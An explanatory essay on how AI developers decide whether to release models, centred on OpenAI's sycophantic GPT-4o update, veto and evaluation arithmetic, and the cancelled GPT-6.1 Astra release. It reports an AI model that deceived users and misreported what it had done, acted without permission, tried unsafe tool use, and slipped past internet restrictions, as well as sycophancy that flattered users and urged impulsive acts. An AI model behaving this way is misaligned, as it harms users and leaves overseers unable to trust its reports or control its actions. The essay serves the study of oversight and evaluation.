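The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its post-mortem, OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

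Before the launch, OpenAI's usual process had four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Long conversations with experienced staff | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
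| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |

None of these checks measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. The testers didn't name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

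OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified withholding an update that had good metrics. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

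The people in the A/B test had presumably seen the same flattery that others complained about over the weekend, but a thumbs-up count can't show that a reply was embarrassingly effusive the way a screenshot with an angry comment can.

The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* relays a less flattering account from the New York Times. An internal team reportedly warned that a planned update was sycophantic, but management overrode the warning because it prioritized engagement metrics. If this was the April update, the warning was more specific than the post-mortem suggests. In both accounts, the company gave popularity metrics more weight than the doubts of its own staff.

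OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and A/B test results were good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try an "alpha" version first, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That remedy would help with flattery that people tire of, but not with flattery they grow attached to. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the model for paying subscribers. It finally retired GPT-4o in February 2026. That month, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits involving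 ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The lawsuits don't prove that the model caused these events, and one user told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of suicide. Still, users can stay loyal to a model for a long time while doctors and lawyers are linking it to serious harm.

### What a tester's flag is worth

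A calculation with invented numbers shows how testers' doubts and users' approval combine. Suppose that 10% of candidate models have a serious behavioural fault, in this case flattery. Testers flag 60% of the flattering models and 15% of the sound ones, and users in an A/B test like 90% of the flattering models and 60% of the sound ones.

| Per 1,000 candidates | Faulty | Sound | Chance of a fault |
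|---|---|---|---|
| Testers flag the model | 60 | 135 | 31% |
| Testers flag it and users like it | 54 | 81 | 40% |
| Testers flag it and users don't like it | 6 | 54 | 10% |
| Testers don't flag it | 40 | 765 | 5% |

Users' approval in the A/B test makes a fault more likely. The flag multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.60/0.15 = 4, from 1:9 to 4:9. Users' approval then multiplies them by 0.90/0.60 = 1.5, to 6:9, which is a 40% chance.

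OpenAI took users' approval as a reason to discount the testers' doubts. That would have been sensible for many other faults, but flattery itself wins the approval that an A/B test measures, so a good result is no reassurance when testers suspect flattery. If testers instead suspected that a model had become slow and unhelpful, and users liked only 30% of such models, a good A/B result would halve the odds of a fault, lowering its probability from 31% to 18%.

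Even at 40%, the model is more likely to be sound than faulty, so the decision depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the chance of a fault, holding the model back is cheaper on average when

cost of releasing a faulty model / cost of delaying a sound one > (1 − p) / p

The right-hand side is 1.5 when p is 40% and 19 when p is 5%. A developer who thinks that releasing a sycophantic model is ten times as bad as delaying a good one should hold back the flagged model and release the unflagged one.

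False alarms, though, delay the release of sound models. In the meantime, users keep an older model that may make more mistakes, and the developer loses income. In the example, 135 of the 195 flags are false alarms. Managers who see that about seven in ten warnings are false may stop paying attention to them.

When testers flag a model, the developer can find out what bothered them before deciding whether to release it. Suppose a test for sycophancy catches 90% of flattering models and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. Of the 195 flagged models, it would fail 54 flattering ones and about 14 sound ones, and only about 5% of those that passed would be flattering. A few days of testing could therefore resolve most of the doubt, but in April 2025 OpenAI had no such test in its release process.

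### Weighted scores and vetoes

A weighted average of test results can hide a warning from one of the tests. Suppose a model scores 9 out of 10 in offline tests, 9 in the A/B test and 4 from expert testers, with weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. Its total is 8, which clears a pass mark of 7, but a rule requiring at least 6 on every check would stop it. Averaging works well if the checks measure the same thing and have independent errors, but not if the expert testers can see something that the other checks can't.

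A veto prevents good scores elsewhere from drowning out an objection, but it multiplies false alarms. Suppose that five reviewers work independently, and that each flags 60% of faulty models and 15% of sound ones. For 100 faulty and 900 sound candidates, the results would be:

| Rule for holding a model back | Faulty models released | Sound models held back |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer objects | 40 | 135 |
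| Any of five reviewers objects | 1 | 501 |
| At least two of five object | 9 | 148 |
| At least three of five object | 32 | 24 |

Giving every reviewer a veto lets almost no faulty models through, but it holds back more than half of the sound ones. Among these rules, it does the least total harm only if releasing a faulty model is more than about 46 times as harmful as delaying a sound one. Requiring two objections to block a release is best when that ratio is between about 5 and 46, and requiring three is best when it is lower. An individual veto therefore makes sense if reviewers suspect that a model helps with biological weapons, but probably not if they suspect that its tone is slightly irritating.

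Real reviewers share blind spots, so five of them will catch fewer faults than the table suggests. BestHub's *Anthropic Engineers Reveal a Pragmatic Framework for Evaluating AI Agents* summarises Anthropic's advice to combine automatic tests, monitoring, A/B tests, user feedback and people reading transcripts, so that each check can catch faults the others miss. In April 2025, OpenAI's formal checks all had the same blind spot.

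Formal tests also raise false alarms. In an engineering guide, Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed, as the test was written, because it used a loophole in the policy to find a better solution for the user. Someone who reads the transcript can see that this was not an ordinary failure, though an airline might object to the solution.

### Staged release and rollback

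Staged release limits the damage from faults that the checks miss. Suppose that a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week. Releasing the new version to all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would harm about 5,000 people in the first week, while releasing it to 1% of them, or 5 million people, would harm about 50. Suppose also that those 5 million people would have 200 similar incidents a week without the fault. Chance alone would seldom move that number by more than about 28, so a rise of 50 would stand out to anyone counting the incidents.

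OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 was itself a small first stage, and it failed because the company measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage. A short stage also misses harm that builds up slowly. In its first explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Rollback depends on how quickly a developer notices a problem and can act on it. With GPT-4o, the problem became clear after two days of monitoring, and the full return to the old version took about another day once begun. OpenAI can now stop some systems far faster. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's safety measures, a "Control Room" can stop output from models in research use within 35 seconds of an order. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitors flagged within 15 minutes a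 model that had slipped past its internet restrictions. Such monitors look for a specific forbidden act. It is harder to set an alarm for a gradual change in personality, although a developer could decide in advance to restore the old version if, for example, complaints about flattery doubled.

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, objects to relying on repairs after release. In a letter described in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that AI companies need the layers of redundancy found in nuclear power plants. His argument is strongest for harm that nobody can reverse. OpenAI could replace a flattering model within days of launch, but switching off an agent doesn't undo a break-in it has carried out. Real use may still be the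 only way to find subtler faults that nobody thought to test for, and releasing to a small group first makes that less dangerous.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model fell short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to tell users accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed the decision.

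The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. It was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when it met an obstacle. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding laziness. A model that seldom stops to ask gets more done but oversteps its instructions more often, so the change might have counted as progress in a weighted score.

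The decision is a change from 2025, when OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, not to block launches. But formal tests found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas the warning in April 2025 came from testers who could not say exactly what was wrong. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would now keep its harder promise and hold back a model with good scores because of such a warning. Mint's account gives no scores or pass mark, so readers can't tell how far short the model fell.

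The cancellation was also a smaller setback than it sounds. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to train future models from the same base model, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as normal business.

In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that its new requirements slow releases. The requirements include safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each generation of models can develop new abilities that make rigorous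 arguments difficult.

### Anthropic's advice on evaluations

A test can justify a veto only if the test is reliable. In November 2026 Anthropic published recommendations for designing, running and reporting safety evaluations. The company uses these evaluations to decide whether a model is ready and which safeguards it needs. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* lists three steps that the company would put first: define what to measure before testing, check AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty.

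Defining the measure first makes it harder to choose one afterwards that makes the model look good. It also draws attention to faults that no test covers, as when OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Results can change with seemingly minor choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended and how the options are arranged. A developer who changes the format between two models may mistake the effect of that change for an improvement in the model.

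Kumari reports that AI graders can overlook harmful content and favour long answers or models from their own company. A grader may also mark a reply as safe because it contains a warning, even though dangerous instructions follow. A human expert can catch that mistake by checking a sample of the grades. In TASTE, a test that Anthropic introduced in August 2026, a model judged proposals for AI safety research and agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. Judging research proposals is harder than spotting a dangerous recipe, so this figure doesn't show how often graders misjudge ordinary replies. A developer also needs to know how often the experts disagree with each other before concluding that the grader is wrong.

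Reporting uncertainty matters because safety failures are rare and the differences between models are small. Suppose that an old model fails in 20 of 500 test conversations and a new one in 15. The failure rate has apparently fallen from 4% to 3%. The margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 500) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

The new model could therefore be 3.3 points better or 1.3 points worse. A release committee that sees only the two percentages would probably conclude that the new model was safer.

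### Who decides, and what outsiders can check

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards for the most serious risks. The group has no veto, because OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs come closer to providing a veto, because they ask for approval from the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist, and for a record of dissenting views. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff to the list of approvers, so that the power to stop a model isn't concentrated at one level of management.

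The people with a say in a release may also be less independent than their separate titles suggest. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety. The company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said this would give safety staff an earlier and more direct part in launch decisions. It also means the head of safety systems reports to someone who is also responsible for delivering research.

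Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust veto big advances in capability. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company can change the policy at any time, and reads it as a plan that depends on trust.

Outsiders can verify some of OpenAI's 2025 promises fairly easily. Anyone can see whether the company announces small updates and lists their limitations, and researchers can measure a released model's sycophancy. But outsiders can't see whether managers overrode a tester's objection, because a model released against a tester's advice looks the same to them as one that everybody approved. Such a case usually becomes public only if the company admits it or somebody leaks it.

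Legal duties make more of the release process visible. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit California's transparency law and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Outsiders can use the framework to compare OpenAI's actions with its stated procedures, but only where those actions are public. In September 2026, six companies made a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR.

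Outside reviews vary in how much they can check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the report alone and could not check it against Anthropic's internal records. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz notes that none of OpenAI's four agreements with outside evaluators covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce is spending six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would also learn how test results inform release decisions.
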